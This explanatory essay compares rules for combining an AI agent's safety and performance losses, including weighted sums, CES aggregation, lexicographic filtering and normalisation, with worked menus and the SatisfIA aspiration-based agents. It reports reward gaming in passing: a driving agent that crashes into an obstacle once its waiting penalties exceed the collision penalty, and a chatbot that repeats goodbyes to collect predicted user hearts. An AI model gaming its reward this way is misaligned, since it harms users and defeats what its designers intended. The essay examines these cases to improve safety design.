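# Combining safety and performance losses: weighted sums, CES aggregation and lexicographic filtering

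## What is being combined, and why a rule is needed

Multi-criteria decision making is the study of choices in which several measures, often in conflict, are used to evaluate the same options. An artificial agent faces such a choice when it has one measure of how well an action serves its task and others of how much harm or disturbance the action may cause. The agent can take only one action at a time, so its designer has to supply a rule for choosing an action based on these measures. The designer can take a weighted sum of the values, combine them with a function that limits how far a good value offsets a bad one, or apply the measures one after another as filters.

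Heitzig (2024) encountered this problem in *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a series of posts on agents that do not maximise anything. The series documents the work of SatisfIA, a volunteer research project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research.

### Goals that leave room for choice

Much work on artificial agents starts from a reward, a number that the agent receives after each step and that its designer wants to be large. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error to increase its total reward. It does this by changing its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation. Because chance affects the outcome, the usual aim is to maximise the expected total reward, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

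The SatisfIA team considers maximising a reward unsafe unless the reward captures everything people want, since a maximiser will exploit any gap between the two. The team instead gives its agents a target range, which it calls an aspiration. In the project's own example, a climate-managing system would have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP. This differs from satisficing, where more of some quantity is better but the agent stops once it has enough. An agent told to reach at least some level is still free to maximise, which an upper limit prevents.

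Heitzig, Dima and Fischer (2024), in *Formal framework, basic algorithm*, use the example of a household robot that shops for apples. The household eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep about five in reserve, so with x apples in stock it sets a target of 21 + (5 − x). They call each change in the stock a Delta and the sum of the changes over the errand the Total. Delta and Total correspond to reward and total reward in reinforcement learning, except that the robot has to make the expected Total equal the target rather than be as large as possible.

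In a smaller version of the errand, the robot can walk to the market, take public transport that arrives in time with probability 2/3, or stay at home. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples. Suppose the target is 2.5 apples in expectation. The robot could walk and buy one pack with probability 5/6, and otherwise stay at home. It could also always take public transport and, if it arrives in time, buy one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs with probability 1/4. Or it could walk and buy two packs with probability 5/12, and otherwise stay at home. All three policies meet the target, but the variance of the number of apples is 1.25 for the first, 4.25 for the second and 8.75 for the third.

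The last policy follows a method that the paper describes but rejects, which is to maximise with some probability and minimise otherwise. In the apple example, this only makes the result erratic. But an agent tasked with restoring the pre-industrial climate could hit its temperature target on average by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

The apple errand shows how large this freedom is. A policy that depends only on where the robot is has three free probabilities, two at home (three actions whose probabilities sum to one) and one at the market. The policies therefore fill a three-dimensional region, and those with an expected Total of exactly 2.5 form a surface within it. A target range of two to three apples leaves a solid piece of the region. Maximisation leaves only one policy, which is to walk and buy two packs.

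This freedom does not by itself make the agent safe. If the agent picked at random among all the policies that meet the target, the outcome would be safe only if harmful policies were rare among them, which the target does not ensure. The agent therefore needs further measures to choose among the ways of doing its task, and the algorithm can use them when it selects actions. At each step the agent selects one action that would leave it at or below the target and one that would leave it at or above, then randomises between them so that the average equals the target. The authors prove that this works for any such pair, provided that the agent's model of the world is correct and the target is within reach. A designer can therefore use safety and performance measures to select the pair without preventing the agent from meeting the target.

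Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend the method to tasks with several quantities at once, such as buying ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. They never merge these quantities into one number, because the target set already fixes which combinations are acceptable. To choose among suitable actions, however, they suggest quite different measures. One is the variance of the Total. Another is "disordering potential", the greatest unpredictability that the agent could later cause in its environment. A third is the distance between the agent's policy and a default policy, which might come from watching people do similar tasks. They propose combining these measures in a weighted sum and choosing the action with a softmin, a random choice that favours low losses.

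### Losses, menus and dominance

A criterion is one aspect on which an agent compares actions, such as side effects or delay. A loss is a number between 0 (best) and 1 (worst) that measures how badly an action does on one criterion, and L_i is the loss on criterion i. Some formulas are easier to write when higher numbers are better, so they use the achievement g_i = 1 − L_i instead of the loss. The menu is the set of actions available to the agent when it chooses.

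The following example has three actions and two criteria. The safety loss might measure side effects, and the performance loss might measure delay. The numbers are illustrative.

| Action | Safety loss L₁ | Performance loss L₂ | Safety achievement g₁ | Performance achievement g₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.98 |

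Action A is cautious and slow, C is quick and disruptive, and B is middling on both counts.

Some menus need no rule for weighing safety against performance, because one action is at least as good as the others on every criterion. An action is dominated if another action on the menu matches or beats it on every criterion and beats it on at least one. If the menu also held an action D with losses of 0.40 on both criteria, B would dominate it, and the agent could discard D without deciding how much safety matters. None of A, B and C dominates another, because each step down the table raises the safety loss and lowers the performance loss. The losses alone therefore do not determine which of the three to choose.

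Dominance also becomes less useful as designers add criteria. Wierzbicki, Granat and Makowski (2007), in *Discrete Decision Problems with Large Number of Criteria*, note that with many criteria nearly every option is undominated, because most options beat each rival on at least one criterion. They were working on a comparison of future energy technologies with about 40 criteria and over 30 options. If scores were random and independent, the chance that one of two given actions dominates the other would be one half with two criteria and about 0.2 per cent with ten. A designer who adds safety criteria therefore leaves more of the decision to the rule that combines them.

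### Compensatory and non-compensatory rules

Rules for combining losses differ in whether a good score can make up for a bad one. *Explainable Decision Making with Lean and Argumentative Explanations* (2022) quotes the standard definition by Yoon and Hwang, under which a choice strategy is compensatory "if trade-offs among attribute values are permitted" and non-compensatory otherwise. Weighted addition is compensatory, whereas a rule that rejects every action with a safety loss above 0.5 is non-compensatory, because no amount of time saved can reverse the rejection.

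Every compensatory rule has an exchange rate, which is how much of one criterion an agent following the rule gives up for one more unit of another. Economists call it the marginal rate of substitution. In the example, switching from A to B raises the safety loss by 0.31 and lowers the performance loss by 0.34. Whether the agent should switch depends on the exchange rate, which the table does not determine.

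Compensation is common in practice. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, written for British officials, concentrates on "classic compensatory MCDA", methods that give each option a single overall score. Wierzbicki and colleagues argue that such methods suit some criteria and not others. Operating costs and investment costs are compensatory because the interest rate on a loan converts one into the other. Their example of criteria with no such conversion is money and human lives. An analyst can still estimate how people trade the two in a given case, but the estimate holds only locally and may change with the context. They note that a decision maker may accept a fixed budget for a rescue programme and still refuse to equate one more life with a given sum.

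Each choice between safety and performance puts a bound on the exchange rate between them, even if nobody states a rate. An agent that takes A over B has in effect valued 0.31 of safety above 0.34 of performance. But this bound holds only at one point. A single rate may not reproduce the agent's choices from other sets of options, and if the agent follows a strict safety threshold, no finite rate does so in general. The question is whether a designer can defend one rate across the whole range of losses. This is often possible for two kinds of cost, but it is much harder for side effects and delay, where the designer may prefer a rule that restricts the trade.

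Some aggregation rules let a high score make up for only part of a low one, and the terminology for them is unsettled. *Monitoring multidimensional phenomena with a multicriteria composite performance interval approach* (2021) is a paper on composite indicators, which are single figures that summarise many statistics. It associates linear rules with complete substitutability and places both the geometric mean and the minimum among non-compensatory approaches. But under a geometric mean a high score makes up for part of a low one, unless the low score is zero, while under the minimum it makes up for nothing. *PEJWAK* (2026), which proposes a new aggregation method, recognises an intermediate class between compensatory and non-compensatory structures. "Limited compensation" is a clearer name for rules of that kind.

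Later work by Heitzig contains an exact version of such a limit. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, design an objective for AI agents that rises with the power of the people around them. They measure a person's power I in bits, so that somebody who can choose among k goals and be sure of attaining the chosen one has log₂ k bits. One of their axioms, "Limited Trade-Off", requires that some reductions in one person's power be too large for any gain by an equally powerful second person to make up. The formula they derive for the power of a group is

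P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over the people in the group and ξ is a positive parameter.

Two people with equal power contribute equal terms to the sum. If one of them loses 1/ξ bits, that person's term doubles and equals the whole of the old sum. The other person's term is always positive, however powerful that person becomes, so the new sum is larger than the old one and P is lower. With ξ = 1, the threshold loss is one bit, or half of the goals a person can be sure of attaining. A large enough gain for the other person can still compensate for a smaller loss. The criteria here are different people's interests, but a designer can impose the same kind of limit on safety and performance.

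The two types of rule can also work together. Wierzbicki and colleagues describe a scheme that adds up compensatory criteria within a group and then compares the groups by a non-compensatory method. For example, an agent with several similar measures of side effects could add them into one safety loss without trading that loss freely against speed.

### Three rules and three choices

Heitzig started from addition, summing two measures of extremity in an apple-gathering task, and objected that a sum sets no limit on trade-offs between its parts. He suggested two alternatives. One is a function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which economists use to describe how easily one input to production can replace another. The other is a sequence of filters. Applied to the menu above, the three rules lead to three different actions:

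- Weighted addition multiplies each loss by a weight and selects the action with the lowest sum, which with equal weights is C.
- CES aggregation combines the achievements through a power mean whose exponent sets how far a high achievement can make up for a low one, and with limited substitution it leads to B.
- Sequential filtering discards the actions whose safety loss lies too far above the lowest on the menu and compares the survivors on performance, which with a strict safety filter leaves A.

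## Weighted sums: a fixed exchange rate between losses

The weighted sum of the losses, which the agent minimises, is

L = Σ wᵢLᵢ.

The weights are positive, and the designer can make them sum to one, because multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of the actions. With one safety loss and one performance loss, the designer then chooses only the safety weight w₁, since the performance weight is w₂ = 1 − w₁.

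### The same rate at every level of loss

If an action's safety loss rises by d, the sum rises by w₁d, and a fall of (w₁/w₂)d in the performance loss cancels this. The exchange rate between the two losses is therefore w₁/w₂, which doesn't depend on how large L₁ or L₂ already is. Under equal weights, a fall of 0.10 in the performance loss makes up for a rise in the safety loss from 0 to 0.10 or from 0.90 to 1, even if a safety loss of 1 represents irreparable damage.

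A designer who dislikes this can raise the safety weight, and on a finite menu a large enough weight imitates strict priority for safety. But a higher weight makes every safety loss count more in the same proportion, so the agent will also accept long delays to avoid trivial side effects. A weight also has meaning only relative to the scales of the losses. If the designer divides delay by a maximum of two hours instead of one, the same delay counts half as much.

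### When trade-offs add up

If two actions have the same loss on some criterion, that loss contributes the same term to both weighted sums, and the term cancels when the agent compares them. The comparison therefore depends only on the criteria on which the actions differ. Decision theorists call this property preferential independence, meaning that how an agent trades some criteria against each other does not depend on the levels of the rest.

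The economist Gérard Debreu proved a converse in 1960. Suppose that at least three criteria matter, and that a person's preferences are consistent and continuous and satisfy preferential independence for every group of criteria. Then an additive value function represents those preferences. (With only two criteria, a further condition is necessary.) Such a function has the form

V = v₁(L₁) + v₂(L₂) + … + vₙ(Lₙ),

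where each vᵢ may be curved. A weighted sum is the special case in which every vᵢ is a straight line, so a designer who uses one assumes both preferential independence and a constant exchange rate.

Preferential independence fails when one safeguard backs up another. Suppose an agent runs inside a sandbox, and a monitor shuts it down if it breaks out, so harm occurs only if both fail. The criteria are the sandbox's probability of failure x, the monitor's probability of failure y, and delay. If the failures are independent, the probability of harm is xy. Suppose a stricter sandbox lowers x from 0.2 to 0.1 but slows the work. If y is 0.5, the stricter sandbox cuts the probability of harm from 0.10 to 0.05, but if y is 0.01, it cuts it only from 0.002 to 0.001. A sensible designer would accept much more delay when the monitor is poor, but a weighted sum allows the same delay in both cases.

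The error can also reverse a ranking. Two safeguards that each fail with probability 0.2 let harm through with probability 0.04. A pair with failure probabilities of 0.01 and 0.6 lets harm through with probability 0.006. Adding the failure probabilities with equal weights gives 0.40 for the first pair and 0.61 for the second, so the sum ranks the first pair as safer even though that pair is nearly seven times as likely to let harm through.

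Addition works much better when the failure of either safeguard causes harm. Failure probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02 then give a probability of harm of 0.0298, close to their sum. For backups, where harm requires both safeguards to fail, the designer can first compute the product xy and then enter it in the weighted sum as a single safety loss.

### An action that no weight selects

For the three actions of the running example, the weighted sums at several safety weights are as follows.

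| Safety weight w₁ | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.440 | 0.360 | 0.272 | C |
| 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.360 | 0.335 | C |
| 0.53 | 0.356 | 0.360 | 0.354 | C |
| 0.54 | 0.349 | 0.360 | 0.360 | A |
| 0.70 | 0.245 | 0.360 | 0.461 | A |

Equal weights lead to C, which has a safety loss of 0.65. When w₁ rises above 0.68/1.28, or about 0.531, the choice switches to A and the safety loss drops at once to 0.05.

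B's two losses are equal, so its weighted sum is 0.36 at every weight. That sum is never the lowest, because w₁ would have to be below 0.523 for it to be lower than A's and above 0.540 for it to be lower than C's.

Plotting the actions with safety loss on the horizontal axis and performance loss on the vertical axis shows why. The best possible action would be at the origin. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the ratio of the weights. To minimise the sum, the agent moves this line as far towards the origin as it can while the line still touches an action. Whatever the slope, that action is a corner of the set of actions on the side facing the origin. B is not such a corner, because it lies just behind the straight line from A to C, as seen from the origin. At B's safety loss of 0.36, the performance loss on that line is 0.349, while B's is 0.36.

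A trade-off curve of this shape is called non-convex. When such a curve has many actions, a weighted sum can skip a whole stretch of compromises. A designer who tries many weights to find out which behaviours are available would find only A and C on this menu, and might conclude that no compromise exists.

Small differences in measurement determine whether an action falls into such a gap. If B had losses of 0.35 instead of 0.36, it would be chosen, but only if the designer set the safety weight within the narrow range between about 0.524 and 0.538.

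*Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions*, a paper on choosing when nobody knows the right weights, proves that moving weight from one criterion to another never makes the agent do worse on the criterion that gains weight. But the agent may do better or worse on criteria whose weights stay the same. For example, if a designer moves weight from delay to side effects, the agent may switch to an action that is worse for privacy, even though privacy's weight hasn't changed.

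A defender of sums can reply that the agent loses nothing by ignoring B. If it chose A with probability 0.49 and C otherwise, its expected losses would be 0.356 for safety and 0.353 for performance, both lower than B's. More generally, an action on a finite menu is not optimal under any weights if and only if some lottery over the other actions has a lower expected loss on every criterion.

But the lottery leads to C about half of the time, while B guarantees a safety loss of 0.36. Whether the lottery is better depends on whether expected loss is a good measure of harm. If harm grows with the square of the safety loss, the lottery has an expected harm of 0.217, against 0.130 for B. The designer should then have squared the losses before adding them, which gives 0.493 for A, 0.259 for B and 0.423 for C, so B has the lowest total. An additive rule can therefore select B, provided that its exchange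 rate varies with the losses. The case for a fixed rate assumes that the losses are already proportional to harm, as the expected-utility argument for sums requires.

### The apple harvest and a hidden weight

Heitzig's objection to sums came from a small task in which an agent has a week to bring home fourteen apples and can harvest or eat at most six each day. The designer wants the agent to avoid extreme actions and tries two losses that seem to express this.

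One loss is the extremity of the aspiration, which measures how close the target is to the edge of what the agent can still achieve after an action. The other is the extremity of the Delta, which measures how close the day's harvest is to the largest or smallest possible one. Both have the form 4(p − ½)², where p is a relative position between a minimum and a maximum. The original formulas write this position as x∖y∖z, which *Satisficing Reinforcement learning* (Dumas, 2023) defines as (y − x)/(z − x). Each loss is therefore 0 in the middle of the range and 1 at either end.

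Neither loss works alone. An agent that minimises the extremity of the aspiration harvests six apples on each of the first two days and two on the third, and then rests. An agent that minimises the extremity of the Delta does nothing for four days, harvests two apples on the fifth, and then has to harvest six on each of the last two days.

Heitzig then adds the losses and finds that the agent still takes six apples on the first day. His comparison uses raw numbers of apples. If the agent harvests *a* apples, the target is 14 − *a* apples from the middle of the achievable range, and the harvest is *a* apples from the middle of the day's range. The sum of the squared distances is 8² + 6² = 100 for six apples and 9² + 5² = 106 for five, so six is better.

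With normalised losses and equal weights, the agent instead harvests nothing on the first day. After harvesting a apples that day, it can finish the week with any total from a − 36 to a + 36. The position of the target in this range is (50 − a)/72, so the extremity of the aspiration is ((14 − a)/36)². The day's harvest can be anything from −6 to 6, so the extremity of the Delta is (a/6)². The sum of the two is 1.049 for six apples, 0.757 for five, 0.158 for one and 0.151 for none.

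Comparing the losses in raw apples therefore implicitly weights the extremity of the aspiration 36 times as heavily as the extremity of the Delta, because the range for the week's total is six times as wide as the range for the day and the losses are squared. Any factor above about 23 would produce the extreme first move. The factor falls to 25 on the second day and 16 on the third, because the range of achievable totals shrinks as fewer days remain.

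The table compares the resulting harvests in whole apples, assuming fourteen are always within reach. The last column gives the sum of the squared daily harvests, a rough measure of how extreme the whole week was.

| What the agent minimises | Harvest on days 1 to 7 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Extremity of the aspiration, day by day | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 76 |
| Extremity of the Delta, day by day | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 | 76 |
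| Their sum in raw apples, day by day | 6, 4, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 58 |
| Their sum after normalisation, day by day | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 4, 5 | 48 |
| Squared harvests over the whole week | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 28 |

(Ties allow small variations. The last apple in the third row may come on a later day, and the last two harvests in the fourth row may change places.)

An agent using the normalised sum does better than one using Heitzig's version and never takes six apples in one day, but it still postpones nine of the fourteen apples to the last two days. This fits Heitzig's diagnosis that single-step losses ignore later actions. Harvesting nothing on the first day looks moderate only because the loss leaves out the larger harvests this makes necessary later. An agent that added up the squared harvests for the whole week in advance would take two apples a day. Heitzig therefore proposed measures that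 look ahead, such as disordering potential and the expected distance between the environment's initial and final states.

The example is weaker evidence against adding losses than it first appears. The extreme first move comes from an unstated weight, and the late rush comes from short-sighted losses. Both problems could also arise if the losses were combined in another way.

### Unintended trades in driving rewards

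Published reward functions have similar problems. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) examines how designers reward self-driving agents for safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for a collision and zero otherwise. The effect of this penalty depends on the size of all the other terms, so its designer cannot judge it alone.

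The review takes its clearest example from an audit of driving rewards by Knox and colleagues. A static obstacle blocks the road, and the agent receives a small penalty for every moment without progress. A human driver would wait, but the agent's penalties for waiting add up and can eventually exceed the penalty for a collision, so driving into the obstacle gives the higher total. Suppose the penalty is 100 points for a collision and one point for each second of waiting. Crashing then scores better than waiting more than 100 seconds, although the designer never chose that exchange rate.

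A larger collision penalty postpones the problem. With a penalty of 1,000 points, the agent would wait for up to 1,000 seconds. But Abouelazm and colleagues point out that risk rises as soon as a vehicle starts to move. If the penalty is very large, an agent that still crashes often may score best by never setting off. A single weight has to prevent both errors, and a value that works on an open road may fail on a blocked one.

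Other trade-offs come from the terms themselves. A term that rewards distance travelled also rewards the agent for driving away from its destination. A penalty for hard braking, meant to improve comfort, can discourage the agent from braking to avoid an accident. Nine of the publications in the review leave out comfort, which is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero.

A fixed collision penalty is also the same for a slow bump and a high-speed crash into a pedestrian. One design in the review replaces it with a penalty proportional to v² + 0.5, where v is the speed at impact. The design still adds this penalty to the other terms, but the penalty at a speed of 10 is now 201 times as large as at a speed near zero. Making one loss nonlinear in this way can correct an error that changing its weight could not.

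### What happened as one weight rose

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta varied a single weight and tested the results on real users. They trained a chatbot with one reward for helpfulness, one for safety and one for pleasing users. For the last, they trained a model on a million examples to predict whether a user would mark a reply with a heart, which users do for about 0.1 per cent of messages.

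The team kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and gave the predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. It then assigned users at random to one of the three chatbots, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
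| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The safety score also fell, by similar amounts for both new chatbots. The 9.7 per cent increase is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 19 per cent. The interval for the larger increase is about 19 to 37 per cent.

Hearts became more expensive as their weight rose. Up to a weight of 0.1, each percentage point of additional hearts cost about 0.4 points of helpfulness. Between 0.1 and 0.3, it cost about 0.7 points. (These ratios are only a rough guide, because the hearts come from users and the helpfulness score from a model.)

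Some of the hearts came from goodbyes, as the "bye" column shows. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely to receive one. The chatbot with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed something unclear. Both new chatbots also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The designers wanted satisfied users, but their reward also encouraged the chatbots to end the conversation. The prediction model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, and the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this.

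The study only partly tests the formula L = Σ wᵢLᵢ, because no single reply was scored by a weighted sum of all three rewards. Each reward applied to a separate set of prompts, and the weights determined how much each set counted in training. The study is therefore better evidence of what happens when one model is trained on competing objectives than of how a weighted sum ranks a fixed set of options.

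Han and colleagues found that simple mixing worked reasonably well and that trying several weights effectively limited the damage. The chatbot with a weight of 0.1 showed no repetitive goodbyes and lost little helpfulness. To control the remaining problem, however, they suggest rewarding hearts only if a reply already has a high helpfulness score, which would replace part of the sum with a constraint.

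### Why designers still use sums

Weighted sums are easy to inspect. With equal weights, C's total of 0.335 consists of 0.325 from safety and 0.010 from performance, so anyone can see that the agent has accepted a large safety loss in return for speed. Sums also take little compute and produce the single number that most training methods need. As long as every weight is positive, an agent that minimizes the sum never selects a dominated action.

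A designer can find the weights by asking people what trades they would accept. If they would accept a rise of at most 0.2 in the performance loss to lower the safety loss by 0.1, the safety weight should be twice the performance weight. To test whether a weighted sum is suitable, the designer can ask the same question at a much higher safety loss. If people accept a larger rise in the performance loss for the same improvement in safety, their exchange rate is not constant, and no pair of weights will represent their preferences.

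Often nobody can justify precise weights. *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* proposes a method for choosing an action without them. For every possible set of weights, the method divides an action's weighted achievement by the highest weighted achievement of any available action. The lowest of these ratios is the action's performance index, and the method selects the action with the highest index. An index of 0.65 guarantees that the action reaches at least 65 per cent of the highest available weighted achievement, whichever weights are right.

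The index looks hard to compute, since there are infinitely many sets of weights, but the paper proves that it equals

ρ = minᵢ gᵢ/gᵢ*,

where gᵢ* is the highest achievement on criterion i that any action on the menu offers. The reason is short. If an action reaches at least a share ρ of the maximum on every criterion, its weighted sum is at least ρ times the weighted sum of the maxima. No action can exceed that sum of maxima, so the share is at least ρ for any weights. It falls to exactly ρ when all the weight is on the action's worst criterion.

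In the running example, the highest achievements are 0.95 for safety and 0.98 for performance. A reaches 100 per cent of the maximum on safety and 31 per cent on performance, B reaches 67 and 65 per cent, and C reaches 37 and 100 per cent. Each action's index is the lower of its two percentages, which gives 0.31 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.37 for C, so the method selects B. No weights give B the highest weighted sum, but it never falls far behind. With equal weights, B's weighted sum is 96 per cent of C's.

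The method gives up compensation to get this guarantee. Only the worst ratio counts, so a gain on any other criterion is worth nothing. When two actions tie, this could leave the agent with a dominated one, so the paper adds a small share of the average ratio to the index. The paper also derives weights from the chosen action, in inverse proportion to its achievements. For B these weights are equal. They describe the trade-off that B represents, but an agent that maximised the sum with these weights would select C instead.

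The index depends on where a criterion's zero lies, but not on its units. If the designer added two points to every performance achievement, A would reach 77 per cent of the maximum on performance and replace B as the choice.

The guarantee also covers weights that few people would defend, including a safety weight of zero, and the paper therefore lets the designer restrict the set of weights. If safety must count at least as much as performance, w₁ lies between 0.5 and 1. A's worst ratio is then 0.94, at equal weights, while B's is 0.67 and C's is 0.37, both at a safety weight of one. This makes A the robust choice, so even a method for unknown weights depends on which weights the designer allows.

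## Normalising the criteria

A weight has meaning only relative to the scale of its loss, so rescaling a loss can change the agent's choice. In the running example, suppose the performance loss is the delay divided by one hour. A then takes 42 extra minutes, B about 22 and C just over one. With equal weights, the agent chooses C. If the designer divides the same delays by two hours and keeps the weights, the performance losses fall to 0.35, 0.18 and 0.01, and the weighted sums become 0.20 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.33 for C. The agent now chooses A, although no delay or side effect has changed. To keep the original trade-off, the designer would have to change the weights to 1/3 for safety and 2/3 for performance.

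Normalisation rescales the criteria so that an agent can compare or combine their values. The choice of method therefore partly determines how much of one criterion the agent will give up for another, even if the designer considers it a technical step.

### Four ways to set a scale

Let x be the raw measurement on a criterion where lower is better, such as minutes of delay. The simplest method divides x by its theoretical maximum, x_max, to give the loss L = x/x_max. This keeps the scale the same across decisions, but x_max may be far larger than any value the agent meets. If x_max for delay is a full day, A's 42 minutes become a loss of 0.03, and delay hardly matters unless its weight is very large.

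Min–max scaling over the menu uses only the available actions:

L = (x − min)/(max − min).

The best action on each criterion gets 0 and the worst gets 1, so nobody needs to know the theoretical limits.

A z-score measures how many standard deviations a value lies above or below the mean μ of the menu:

z = (x − μ)/σ.

Every criterion then has the same spread. However, a single extreme action can shift both μ and σ. At least one z-score is also negative unless all the values are equal, so a rule that multiplies achievements cannot use z-scores.

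The fourth method uses fixed reference points. Before seeing any menu, the designer chooses a good and a bad level for each criterion and assigns them losses of 0 and 1 respectively. The designer then asks people to imagine an option at the bad level on every criterion and to say which criterion they would most like to move to the good level. That move, or swing, scores 100, and people rate the other swings against it. These ratings, rescaled to sum to one, are called swing weights.

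If the safety swing scores 100 and saving an hour of delay scores 50, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. If the bad level of delay is two hours instead, and every minute matters equally, saving the whole delay should score 100 and the weights become equal. The exchange rate between side effects and minutes is the same in both cases, because people rated each weight together with its range.

Swing weights take the most work because somebody has to judge how serious the bad safety level is. Other methods can leave this judgement implicit. For instance, min–max scaling with equal weights gives the gap between the safest and least safe actions the same importance as the gap between the fastest and slowest, however large or small those gaps are.

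### How useless options change the choice

With min–max scaling and equal weights, C no longer wins in the running example. A and C tie at 0.50, and B comes last at 0.508. Adding an option that no sensible agent would take can break the tie. For example, A dominates both E, with losses of (0.65, 1.00), and F, with losses of (1.00, 0.70).

| Menu | A | B | C | Choice | Equivalent safety weight on the original losses |
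|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.500 | 0.508 | 0.500 | A or C | 0.53 |
| A, B, C, E | 0.347 | 0.432 | 0.500 | A | 0.62 |
| A, B, C, F | 0.500 | 0.413 | 0.316 | C | 0.42 |

The changes follow from the weights in the last column, because dividing a loss by its range has the same effect as dividing its weight by that range. E widens the range of performance losses from 0.68 to 0.98, so each minute of delay counts for less and the agent switches to the safest action. F widens the range of safety losses from 0.60 to 0.95, which favours the fastest action. The original menu gives a weight of 0.531, at which A and C tie and a weighted sum of the unscaled losses switches between them. The same tie occurs on any menu where one action is both safest and slowest and another is both fastest and least safe, because min–max scaling gives them losses of (0, 1) and (1, 0).

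Z-scores behave similarly. On the original menu, C leads A by only 0.0002. Adding E makes A win, and adding F makes C win clearly.

Some dependence on the menu is reasonable, since whether a delay is long may depend on the alternatives. But an agent's menu changes at every step, and under these methods its exchange rate changes too. Anyone who can add bad options to the menu can steer the agent without offering it anything better. Small differences can also become decisive. If the menu contains only two actions, with safety losses of 0.001 and 0.002, min–max scaling turns these losses into 0 and 1.

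The performance index for unknown weights, described above, is also menu-based but does not have all of these faults. It divides each achievement by the highest one on the menu. A dominated action can never raise that maximum, so adding E or F would not change the index's choice, although adding a better action might.

### Which rescalings leave a choice unchanged

Economists have studied the same problem in environmental indices, which combine measurements such as air and water pollution into one number. Ebert and Welsch (2003) warn in *Indikatoren der Umweltqualität* that many indices in use can lead to contradictory conclusions about the state of the environment. In *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, Welsch calls an index meaningful if its ranking of situations does not depend on the units of measurement.

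Whether an index passes this test depends on the type of scale and on whether the units of different criteria can change separately or only together. A ratio scale has a true zero but an arbitrary unit, like delay in minutes or hours. An interval scale also has an arbitrary zero, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. An ordinal scale gives only the order.

Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, used social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's preferences, to work out which indices are meaningful for different types of scale. If the variables are positive and on ratio scales, each with its own unit, the index has to be a weighted geometric mean or a transformation of one that keeps its ranking. Changing a unit doesn't affect this ranking, because multiplying g₁ by a constant c multiplies g₁^w₁ × g₂^w₂ by c^w₁ for every action. If the units can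 only change together, many more indices are meaningful, including the power means used in CES aggregation. But if the variables are on interval scales, each with its own zero and unit, only an index that follows a single variable is meaningful, so no compromise between variables is possible.

The table shows the results of the test for five decision rules, with equal weights where a rule needs them. The worst-case rule chooses the action whose larger loss, safety or performance, is smallest. The filter keeps actions whose safety loss exceeds the lowest by at most 10 per cent of the range of safety losses on the menu, then chooses the fastest of them. Its cut-off therefore also depends on the menu.

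| Rule | Rescalings that never change the choice | A rescaling that changes the choice among A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Adding a constant to any loss; multiplying all losses by the same positive number | Halving the performance losses: from C to A |
| Geometric mean | Multiplying any achievement by a positive number | Halving the performance losses: from B to A |
| Worst-case rule | Any increasing transformation, if it is the same for all losses | Halving the safety losses: from B to C |
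| Strict lexicographic order | Any increasing transformation, even a different one for each loss | None that keeps the order |
| Filter with relative slack | Adding a constant to any loss; multiplying any loss by a positive number | Raising the safety losses to the fourth power: from A to B |

The lexicographic order is the most robust because it uses the least information. It never compares the size of a safety gap with the size of a performance gap.

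Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge (2019), in *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights*, list greater robustness to ratio-scale rescaling among the geometric mean's advantages and give the Human Development Index as an example of its use. But this robustness applies to rescaling the numbers that go into the mean, which here are achievements of the form 1 − L, rather than the losses themselves. Measuring delay against two hours instead of one halves A's performance loss and raises its achievement from 0.30 to 0.65, while C's rises only from 0.98 to 0.99. The achievements don't change by a common factor, so the chosen action can change. Min–max scaling causes a different problem. It gives the worst action on each criterion an achievement of zero, which a high achievement on the other criterion cannot offset in a geometric mean.

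### The claim that only z-scores are admissible

Wolfert (2026), in *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making*, argues that this whole choice of methods is an illusion, because only a weighted sum of z-scores is valid. The argument builds on a theory of preference measurement by Jonathan Barzilai and has four premises:

1. Only differences between preference scores have meaning, so replacing every score p on a criterion by ap + b, with a positive, loses no information.
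2. An agent may combine criteria only if their scores have a common unit, so that no criterion dominates because of its scale.
3. All criteria need a common and stable zero point, and only linear aggregation of differences from that point is meaningful.
4. Equivalent information about preferences must never lead to conflicting rankings.

Z-scores set the zero at the mean and use the standard deviation as the unit. Wolfert then finds the single number that best represents an option's z-scores by minimising the weighted squared distance to them, which gives their weighted mean. Wolfert treats this minimisation only as a mathematical device and concludes that raw weighted means, geometric means and distance-based methods are all inadmissible.

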